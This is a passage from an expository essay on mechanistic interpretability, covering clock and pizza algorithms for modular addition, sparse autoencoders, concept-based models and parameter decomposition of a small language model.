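| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 hidden units replaced by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Hidden activations reduced to the ten directions for the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the five frequencies deleted from the scores | 0.00000007 |
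| The ten directions deleted from the hidden activations | 5.27 |

Without those ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, which would result in a loss of 4.73. Deleting any one of the five frequencies seriously harmed its performance, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.

This is much better evidence than zeroing a super weight, which showed only that Llama-7B needed that weight. Here the researchers removed nearly everything their account left out, and the network improved. They could also test it on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, they found that it had been building the wave calculation steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight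 decay removed what the network had memorised.

Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same identity but different frequencies: one kept 2, 9, 19 and 31, another 40, 44 and 53, a third 31, 45, 49 and 52, and the last 17, 32, 42 and 51. Nothing about addition favours one frequency over another. If we rename every number a as 2a modulo 113, the addition table is still correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but the wave with frequency 14 now has frequency 7. So "the network uses frequency 14" describes only the first training run, while the identity describes all five.

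Finding the pattern also depended on choosing the right waves. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed much harder to interpret, because their weights contain all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the weights become sparse if the analyst first replaces each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, the network can add their logarithms, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. A network that looks unreadable may therefore only need better coordinates, but researchers know which ones to try for arithmetic and have no such guide for language.

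### Clocks and pizzas

The identity describes adding two angles, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and found that similar networks can use a different one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight.

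The clock algorithm has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies each value by an attention weight, and both depend on the inputs. With constant attention the weights are fixed, so the model can only add the values. Networks with constant attention still placed the numbers on a circle, but they then used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two inputs, a point inside the circle.

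On a twelve-hour clock face, the pairs 3 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6. Their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9 through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. In general, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Hidden units can turn the half-angle in this formula into the full angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and two ReLU units together can compute an absolute value. The final scores of the two procedures are

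clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint cannot distinguish the sums 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with constant attention. When they restricted it to one circle, its overall accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and its accuracy was zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles its overall accuracy was 91.4 per cent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In that network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network with ordinary attention also became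 less accurate when restricted to one circle, but its errors did not depend on the difference between a and b.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks changing at higher levels of attention. Some may have combined the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks met a strict test for having circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. All the networks in these comparisons answered every test question correctly, so counting mistakes could not have told them apart.

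### A common description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, a hidden unit with a single frequency is active only for a certain group of answers. Units with another frequency respond to different groups, and the right answer is the one that belongs to the group of every active unit.

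The theory explains why the networks need so few frequencies. If the frequencies are chosen at random, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the paper's formula implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer will outscore every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' networks kept three to five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also trained networks with one to four layers. They could replace the hidden units with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings.

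The description covers both procedures partly because it leaves out how a network computes its waves. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the description to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. The result is useful, but it settles the disagreement by describing the networks at a level where clocks and pizzas don't differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. They took one published model of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and analysed all the hidden units with the same frequency together, just before the ReLU. In both networks, more than 99 per cent of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the filled disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They then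 compared 703 networks of several designs. In those with either kind of attention, units tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together, which is another sign of the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

That conclusion may be too strong. Their measurements concern the hidden units before the ReLU, while Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the output scores, where the two networks clearly differed. Nanda and colleagues' results also fit the pizza formula poorly. If their network had followed it exactly, cos(w(a + b)) and its sine counterpart would have explained about 81 per cent of the variation along its ten directions, because of the extra factor. The measured figures were 93 to 98 per cent. A network could begin with pizza-like midpoints and still end with scores closer to a clock's. All these researchers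 accept the general form of the answer, a sum of waves that peaks at a + b, but they disagree about the steps in between, even though they can inspect every weight and test every input.

### Several perfect explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a circuit could single out one explanation. They chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. That makes 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

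Researchers generally explain a network in one of two ways. In the first, they look for a small circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and several interpretations of each circuit that were consistent with its activations. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", but AND if we count only 2.

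In the second approach, researchers begin with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps. XOR has several possible algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and combines them, while another combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". To test for a step, researchers copy the activations of some units from one input into the network's run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

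These explanations are incompatible in that they describe different steps or locations for the same behaviour, whereas a difference only in level of detail would not be a problem. The tests are causal and the scores are perfect, so more careful testing would not help us choose between them. Regression has the same difficulty when several sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

XOR probably exaggerates the difficulty, because an explanation has to be correct on only four inputs. A network with a richer task gives researchers more ways to prove an explanation wrong. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested one by predicting failures on long nested lists. But larger networks also contain far more circuits, too many to list. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations at once if they required each only to predict the network's behaviour or help people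 control it. Researchers who want a unique explanation would need stricter tests, or several kinds of test together.

### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers usually don't know a language model's features in advance, and those features rarely correspond to single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and called this superposition.

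Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). We measure each feature by multiplying the activations by its direction and adding up the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which makes the reading exactly right. If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features show up at half their true strength. If all three are present, the activations are (0, 0), the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time. That condition seems plausible for text, since most passages cover only a small fraction of possible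 topics.

The example also shows why single units are hard to interpret. The first activation rises with the first feature and falls with the second and third, so it doesn't measure any one of them alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions from the activations of a larger one. Let x be the list of activations at one position in a text. The autoencoder computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

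f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Training adjusts the matrix A, the directions d and the constants b and c to minimise, on average over many texts,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the lasso penalty sets most of the strengths to zero for any given text. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and try to describe what those passages have in common.

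Many of the resulting features are easy to understand, and researchers can test what a feature does by changing its strength. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which is a clearer demonstration than anyone has given for a single weight in a large model.

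Yet a sparse autoencoder may not find the same features each time it is trained. In the two-dimensional example, the activations (0.5, 0.87) are the sum of d₁ and d₂, at a total strength of 2, but they are also a single feature in their own direction, at a strength of 1. If the first two features often occur together, giving the combination its own direction lowers the penalty. One autoencoder might therefore learn "red" and "triangle" while another learns "red triangle", and both could rebuild the activations accurately.

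Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random seed. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they matched features between autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models and with several types of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with a lasso penalty shared more features between seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same level of sparsity.

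The language model was identical in every run, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders. Each autoencoder has about a billion weights, in two matrices of 4,096 by 131,072. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Later work has made the features more repeatable. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK autoencoders with well-chosen designs reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features, where 1 means identical. This does not directly contradict the figure of 30 per cent, because an average similarity is not comparable with a percentage of shared features. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) made the results considerably more stable in image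 models by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

But a method can produce the same result every time even when many others fit equally well, as the minimum-norm rule does with coefficients. A constraint that makes autoencoders find the same features may have brought them closer to the model's own features, or it may only have led them all to the same one of many good descriptions. Causal tests don't settle this either. If strengthening the "red triangle" direction makes a model produce text about red triangles, the model may still represent "red" and "triangle" separately, because the direction is the sum of the two and strengthening it strengthens both.

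Features are still a real improvement on raw weights, because a researcher can say what a feature responds to and check the claim on new text. What carries over from the weights is the difficulty of claiming that this feature, and not some mixture of it with others, is the unit in which the model computes. (Parameter decomposition, a newer method, looks for such units in the weights instead of the activations.)

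### Circuits with a measured variance

Until recently, few papers reported how much a circuit changes when the data change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard propose treating a circuit-finding method as a statistical estimator, like the formula for a regression coefficient. They studied EAP-IG, a leading method that scores each connection by estimating how much the output would change if researchers swapped the connection's activation for the one from an altered prompt. The highest-scoring connections form the circuit.

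The researchers drew new samples of prompts, reworded them, changed the method's settings and added noise to the swapped activations. The circuits varied a good deal in structure and were sensitive to the settings, so the researchers recommend routinely reporting how stable circuits are.

A simple way to measure how much a circuit varies between samples of prompts is to calculate the overlap. If two samples give circuits of 100 connections each, with 60 in common, the circuits contain 140 different connections, of which 43 per cent are shared. A researcher could also report how often each connection appears over many samples. A connection found in 98 samples out of 100 deserves more confidence than one found in 55. This frequency is the closest thing a circuit has to a standard error, but it measures only how much the method's results vary. If two circuits explain a behaviour equally well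 and the method always finds the same one, the variance will be zero and the researcher will miss the other circuit.

### Choosing the concepts before training

Another response is to build features into a model instead of searching for them once it is finished. Weight-sparse transformers do this by limiting the connections, but researchers still have to work out what each unit means. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) of Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, choose the meanings first. They object that a feature from an autoencoder may help rebuild an activation without having any causal role in the model's calculation.

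Steerling-8B is a language model trained to predict both text and labels for the concepts in it. To create the labels, its developers collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal vector as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by that concept's strength, plus a part that the labelled concepts don't cover. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum of the contributions from these concepts and the remaining part. If a concept has strength 2 and its direction contributes 0.5 per unit to the score for "cold", it adds 1 to that score. A user can reduce a concept's strength to make the model rely on it less.

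This restores much of what made the Apgar coefficient readable, and it seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In a series of smaller models, the built-in concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

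The company made these measurements itself, and the exact sum covers only the last step. The concept module contains 4 per cent of the parameters. The rest of the model computes how strongly each concept applies to a passage, and it is mostly an ordinary transformer, no easier to interpret than any other. A concept's label can also be wrong or incomplete, because the annotator can make mistakes and the model can use the concept's strength to carry other information. Many of the 33,000 concepts must overlap, so two training runs could divide the credit for a word differently between, say, "winter" and "cold weather". Training the model again with a different seed and comparing the contributions for the same sentences would show how often that happens.

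## Splitting the weights of a small language model into components

A sparse autoencoder divides a network's activations into features but doesn't explain the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves by rewriting each matrix as a sum of simpler matrices that each do one job. Researchers can then try to interpret those jobs instead of individual weights.

### One matrix with two operations

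The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). It is also the sum of two other matrices:

[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

For the input (1, 1), the first matrix on the right gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0), so the output comes entirely from the first. For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (1, −1). The 2 in the top left corner is 1.5 from one operation plus 0.5 from the other, and the 1 beside it is 1.5 minus 0.5, so reading the entries one at a time would reveal neither operation.

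Both matrices on the right have rank one, so each can be written as uvᵀ for two lists of numbers u and v. A rank-one matrix measures how much of the pattern v is in the input and outputs u scaled by that amount. The first matrix has v = (1, 1), so it responds to the sum of the inputs, while the second has v = (1, −1) and responds to their difference.

There are infinitely many other ways to split the same matrix. One is to separate its rows:

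[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = [[2, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, 2]]

The row split needs both its parts for (1, 1) and for (1, −1), so the sum-and-difference split uses fewer parts for those inputs. But if the matrix received only (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the row split would be the better choice. The first row alone would produce the output (3, 0) and the second row alone would produce (0, 3), while the sum-and-difference split would need both its parts each time. The entries of the matrix therefore aren't enough to determine its parts. Researchers also need to know which inputs it receives and have rules for choosing between splits.

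### How the method finds the parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a small but complete language model. The team, led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on The Pile, a large collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

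The procedure, called adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows.

1. Give each matrix a supply of rank-one parts, which the researchers call subcomponents. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network in superposition has more features than dimensions.
2. Subtract the sum of the parts from the original matrix and keep the difference as a leftover. The parts and the leftover then always add up to the original weights.
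3. Train a second network to read the model's activations and estimate how much the model needs each part at each token. The estimate, called causal importance, runs from 0 to 1.
4. Remove some of the parts that the model supposedly doesn't need, completely or partly, and measure how far its output moves. The measure is the KL divergence from the original output.
5. Adjust the parts and the second network to reduce a total loss, and repeat.

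If gᵢ is the estimated importance of part i, the altered matrix at a given token is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with each mᵢ between gᵢ and 1

plus some fraction of the leftover. A part with importance 1 must stay as it is, and a part with importance 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The total loss has five terms, and each rules out a different kind of bad solution.

| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
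|---|---|---|
| Leftover | The size of the leftover matrices | Parts that don't add up to the original weights |
| Importance | The total importance of all parts at each token | Calling every part necessary |
| Frequency | Parts that are important at many tokens | One part doing two unrelated jobs |
| Random removal | Changes in output after removing random amounts of unneeded parts | Calling a necessary part unneeded |
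| Adversarial removal | Changes in output after the most damaging removal a search can find | Parts that seem unneeded only because they cancel out |

For a part that matters at n tokens, the frequency term is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n), which grows slightly faster than n. This value is about 4,609 for one part that matters at 512 tokens, and about 4,099 in total for two parts that matter at 256 tokens each. Training therefore tends to split a part that does two jobs into two parts, even though the importance term is the same for both arrangements.

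Cancellation is a problem if, for example, training splits a weight of 3 into 3, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so both seem unneeded, but an adversary would remove only the −5, making the weight 8. The same test also rules out a split in which every training text gets its own invented part that reproduces the right output for that text alone. Deleting all the other parts would leave the output correct, but the adversary can switch them back on and make it wrong.

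The five terms conflict, and researchers choose how much each one counts. If they penalise importance too heavily, the parts no longer reproduce the model's output, and with too light a penalty, too many parts are in use at once. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that they chose the best terms. The resulting parts depend on these choices as well as on the network, much as the minimum-norm coefficients in the cancer study depended on the analyst's rule.

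### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network, so 10,000 parts of a model with 28 million weights would take up 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts each input should use, and the method gave the right answer in small test networks only for a narrow range of settings. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, but gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

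Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey make these criticisms in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), which introduced the second version. They switched to rank-one parts, each of which takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million for a 768 by 3,072 matrix. They also replaced the gradients with a learned estimate of importance, which they tested by removing random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts. The method recovered the correct parts of toy networks where these were already known, including two networks that had been too difficult for the first version.

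Random removal was too weak a test for language models. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each contribute 0.01 to an output, half positively and half negatively. Removing a random fraction of each part typically moves the output by about 0.09, but fully removing only the 500 positive parts moves it by 5. When the Goodfire team trained a decomposition without an adversary, they could find removals that made its predictions worse than random guessing. The 2026 version added the adversary and the frequency term.

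Giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict, because the 1,000 parts in this example may be doing nothing useful. In the tests of the finished decomposition, the adversary therefore had to choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so it could exploit a systematic fault but not the accidental noise in a single text.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

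Of the 38,912 parts supplied in training, 9,972 ended up in use. On average the model needed 205 of them at each token, which is still a lot to read but far fewer than 28 million weights. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text when they kept different sets of parts.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of the original model's training needed to reach that loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
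| All parts, without the leftovers | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Needed parts and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 11.8 |

With only the needed parts, the model's perplexity rises from about 15 to 19. It then predicts about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training, as the last column shows. That comparison makes the drop look worse than the perplexity does, because a language model improves quickly at first and slowly later. The 205 parts may not fully explain what the model learned in the remaining seven eighths of its training.

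The adversarial results are less encouraging. When the adversary had 20 steps to search for a damaging removal, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 25.3 with 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of only about 8. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore ruins the model completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this may not matter if the removals people make when studying or editing a model are unlikely to be damaging. But they say it is unclear how much robustness is enough and whether their decomposition has it. They don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, though they suspect that better versions could achieve substantially more.

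### Comparison with transcoders

The main rival methods use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is a wide substitute for a feed-forward network, trained to produce the same output with only a few of its units active. When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with a similar number of active elements.

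The comparison favoured the decomposition because it had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained only to match each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders to match the final output too, the decomposition lost its advantage. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition.

However, those transcoders worked only on inputs from the original model, which they had been trained on. When they received inputs that other transcoders had already altered, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The decomposition did about equally well in both tests. This supports the claim that its parts come from the model's own computation, because a substitute that has only learned to give the right outputs can't be expected to work when the rest of the model changes.

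The decomposition also seems to avoid feature splitting, a common problem in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available parts. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 parts were active at least once in a million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 uses a different threshold.) By contrast, transcoders given eight times as many units used nearly all of them.

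A second test is less convincing. When two sets of transcoders were compared, 57 per cent of the features in the smaller set had more than one close match in the larger set. The same comparison between the smallest and largest decompositions gave 2.7 per cent. But parts from different decompositions tend not to match closely at all, so few could have had more than one match.

### Different parts from different seeds

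Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with five seeds and compared the parts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They matched each part to the most similar part in another run and averaged these similarities.

| Compared between seeds | Average similarity of closest matches |
|---|---|
| Parts, v only | 0.52 |
| Parts, u only | 0.48 |
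| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |

Whole parts match less well than u or v alone because their similarity is the product of the similarities of u and v. The figure of 0.28 is far above the 0.01 for untrained parts, so the runs have something in common, but it is far too low to say that two runs have found the same parts. The ordinary transcoders were much more consistent across runs, although consistency alone doesn't show that a method has found what the network uses.

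Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that an operation may need more than one dimension. For example, a network might use the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to pass two numbers along unchanged. This matrix is the sum of [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and also of [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. If the network always needs both dimensions, the two splits are equally good and only the sum has a meaning, so two analysts who split the matrix differently could still agree about the operation.

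If that were the main cause, grouping related parts into larger components should make the results of different runs similar. The Goodfire team tried this, and the similarity rose only to 0.32. They had not tuned the grouping method carefully, so a better one might raise the similarity further. For now, the parts, like the original weights, do not have a single value that fits the evidence.

### Attention spread over several heads

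Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. The decomposition allows a component to span several heads, and in the model's second attention layer most of the query and key components have sizeable weights in more than one. This is only weak evidence that the heads perform an operation together, because a component can have weights in a head without having any effect there.

Breaking the attention score into contributions from pairs of parts gives better evidence. Each contribution is the product of how strongly the current token activates a query part, how strongly an earlier token activates a key part, and how well the two parts fit together. If these are 2, 3 and 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The entries of the raw matrices are arbitrary because queries and keys can be transformed together without changing the attention scores, but the fit between two parts stays the same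 under this transformation.

One pair of query and key parts, active at nearly every token, matches most strongly when the two tokens are close together. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them. Removing any other query part had almost no effect on this attention. The common pattern of attending to the previous token therefore seems to be a single operation shared by several heads, and a researcher who examined one head would see only part of it.

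Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It affects the output mainly when a matching key part has responded to "it" or "there" earlier in the text, as in "it is" or "there seems". The pair sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This error is useful to an interpreter because the proposed mechanism explains it.

### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 per cent. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would still produce "her". When they deleted everything outside the set, they needed only six parts, which form two pathways. In one, the last attention layer carries the information "female" from "princess" to "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns that could follow it more likely.

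The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". After "The princess lost", they give "her" a probability of 89.5 per cent. The full model is much less sure, which suggests that the six parts may not fully explain its prediction. When an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.05 per cent. The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they don't include whatever stops the model from predicting something else.

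Searching with the adversary present gave a set of 150 parts that still gave "her" a probability of 44.3 per cent under adversarial removal. The same two pathways stand out among them. Removing one part of the first pathway from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The corresponding set for "The prince lost" includes 95 of the 150 parts, but not the ones that carry femaleness. The model seems to predict "his" unless something contradicts it. Nobody has explained all 150 parts.

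A second example shows more directly why the simpler test, deleting everything outside the circuit, can mislead. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7 per cent. Removing the parts that write the second attention layer's output lowered this probability to 1.5 per cent in the real model. The same removal in the pruned circuit lowered it to 2.1 per cent when an adversary controlled the parts outside the circuit. When the researchers deleted those outside parts instead, the probability stayed at almost 100 per cent, as if the attention layer didn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on circuits is misleading in the same way, because researchers rarely test a circuit against combinations of removals chosen by an adversary.

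### Editing the model by hand

If a part's description is right, changing the part should have a predictable effect. The team tested this on a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left v alone, so the part would still respond to emoticons, and replaced u with the direction that raises the score for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o", with limited effects on other text.

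The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, which learns a small correction from examples. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in the rest of the data. LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. Still, the hand edit required no training after the decomposition, and the researchers could explain beforehand why it should work. By comparison, zeroing a super weight has a large effect that nobody could have predicted from the weight's value.

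But the example is favourable, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons knowing that the model had a few parts that did little besides handle them. They describe the result as preliminary. They also found the LoRA training examples by looking for places where the part was important, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would work without the decomposition.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

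Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, published in July 2026, saves computing power by decomposing only the operations behind a chosen kind of text. It trains on two streams of text. For the target text, a small set of parts must reproduce the model's output even when an adversary removes any amount of the leftover matrices. For other text, the leftovers stay fully switched on and perform most of the computation. Without the second stream, the parts could take any values in directions the target text never uses, and editing them would then have unpredictable effects on other text.

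Applied to the Goodfire model on CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, the method found 1,638 parts, with about 90 in use at each token. This took roughly 7 per cent of the computation that the full decomposition had required. A model built from these parts alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language tested. Because this decomposition covers only one kind of text, 15 separate decompositions would take more computation than decomposing the whole model once, if the other kinds needed as much as CSS.

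In a separate test on the same model, the researchers targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on v. This test is easier than the full decomposition because two short prompts involve fewer operations. The runs found 77 parts, whereas the same prompts use 1,708 parts of the full decomposition. Two operations that always occur together in the target text can merge into one part, so the number of parts depends on the chosen text.

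Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 parts in a larger model, which has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token matrices. The model normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they removed the parts specific to these two completions, the model could no longer complete either line, but its predictions on other text were almost unchanged. They then took two pairs of parts, each with one part from each completion, and swapped the u's within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", although the parts had not been trained to work after such a swap. The researchers say these were the only two pairs they tried.

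These are short memorised phrases, and a fact that the model can express in many ways would be harder to change. The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If two parts of a network can each do the same job, training favours keeping one and leaving the other in the leftovers. This happened in a toy network built with duplicate mechanisms, and there are signs of it in the CSS decomposition. Someone who removed dangerous knowledge this way might leave a second copy behind.

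### What a large model would require

The largest model in these experiments is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the leading models are several orders of magnitude larger. The amount of computation needed is an obvious obstacle to decomposing them. The network that estimates importance in the Goodfire decomposition has about 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. At the same ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need a network with 800 billion. The researchers don't claim that the ratio must stay the same, and they expect more efficient designs to help.

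Once the small model had been split, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a label for each of 10,000 parts after reading up to 30 passages in which the part was important. Some labels are incomplete. The labels for two query parts omit that these parts respond mainly to a position near the start of a text, and one part in the princess pathway responds to scientific writing as well as to words about women. In a separate test, a language model tried to pick out the one passage that didn't share a part with the others. The parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. A stricter check would be to remove a part and restore it only where it should matter according to its description, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for single weights.

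Even accurate labels would leave the calculation partly unexplained. The diagrams of the pronoun circuit show how strongly one part influenced another on one sentence, but nobody could compute the model's output from them. That would require a description of how the parts interact inside the feed-forward layers, where the network applies its nonlinear function, and researchers have barely begun to work this out.

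A convincing result on a large model would have to meet several conditions that the small-model result meets only in part. The selected parts should predict text nearly as well as the full model, rather than only as well as a version from early in its training. Edits planned from the parts' descriptions should work on new text, including tasks not chosen for convenience, and should work about as well as LoRA. Removing any combination of supposedly unneeded parts that an engineer might plausibly choose should do little harm.

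It is less clear whether different runs must produce the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a real network may have no "ground truth" set of mechanisms and may instead have a range of equally good decompositions. In that case, a researcher could still make claims that hold for all of them, such as which operation a group of parts performs together or what a planned edit will do. To claim that the network contains one particular part, the researcher would need runs with different seeds to produce the same part, which the method has so far not achieved.

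## Measures that summarise all the weights at once

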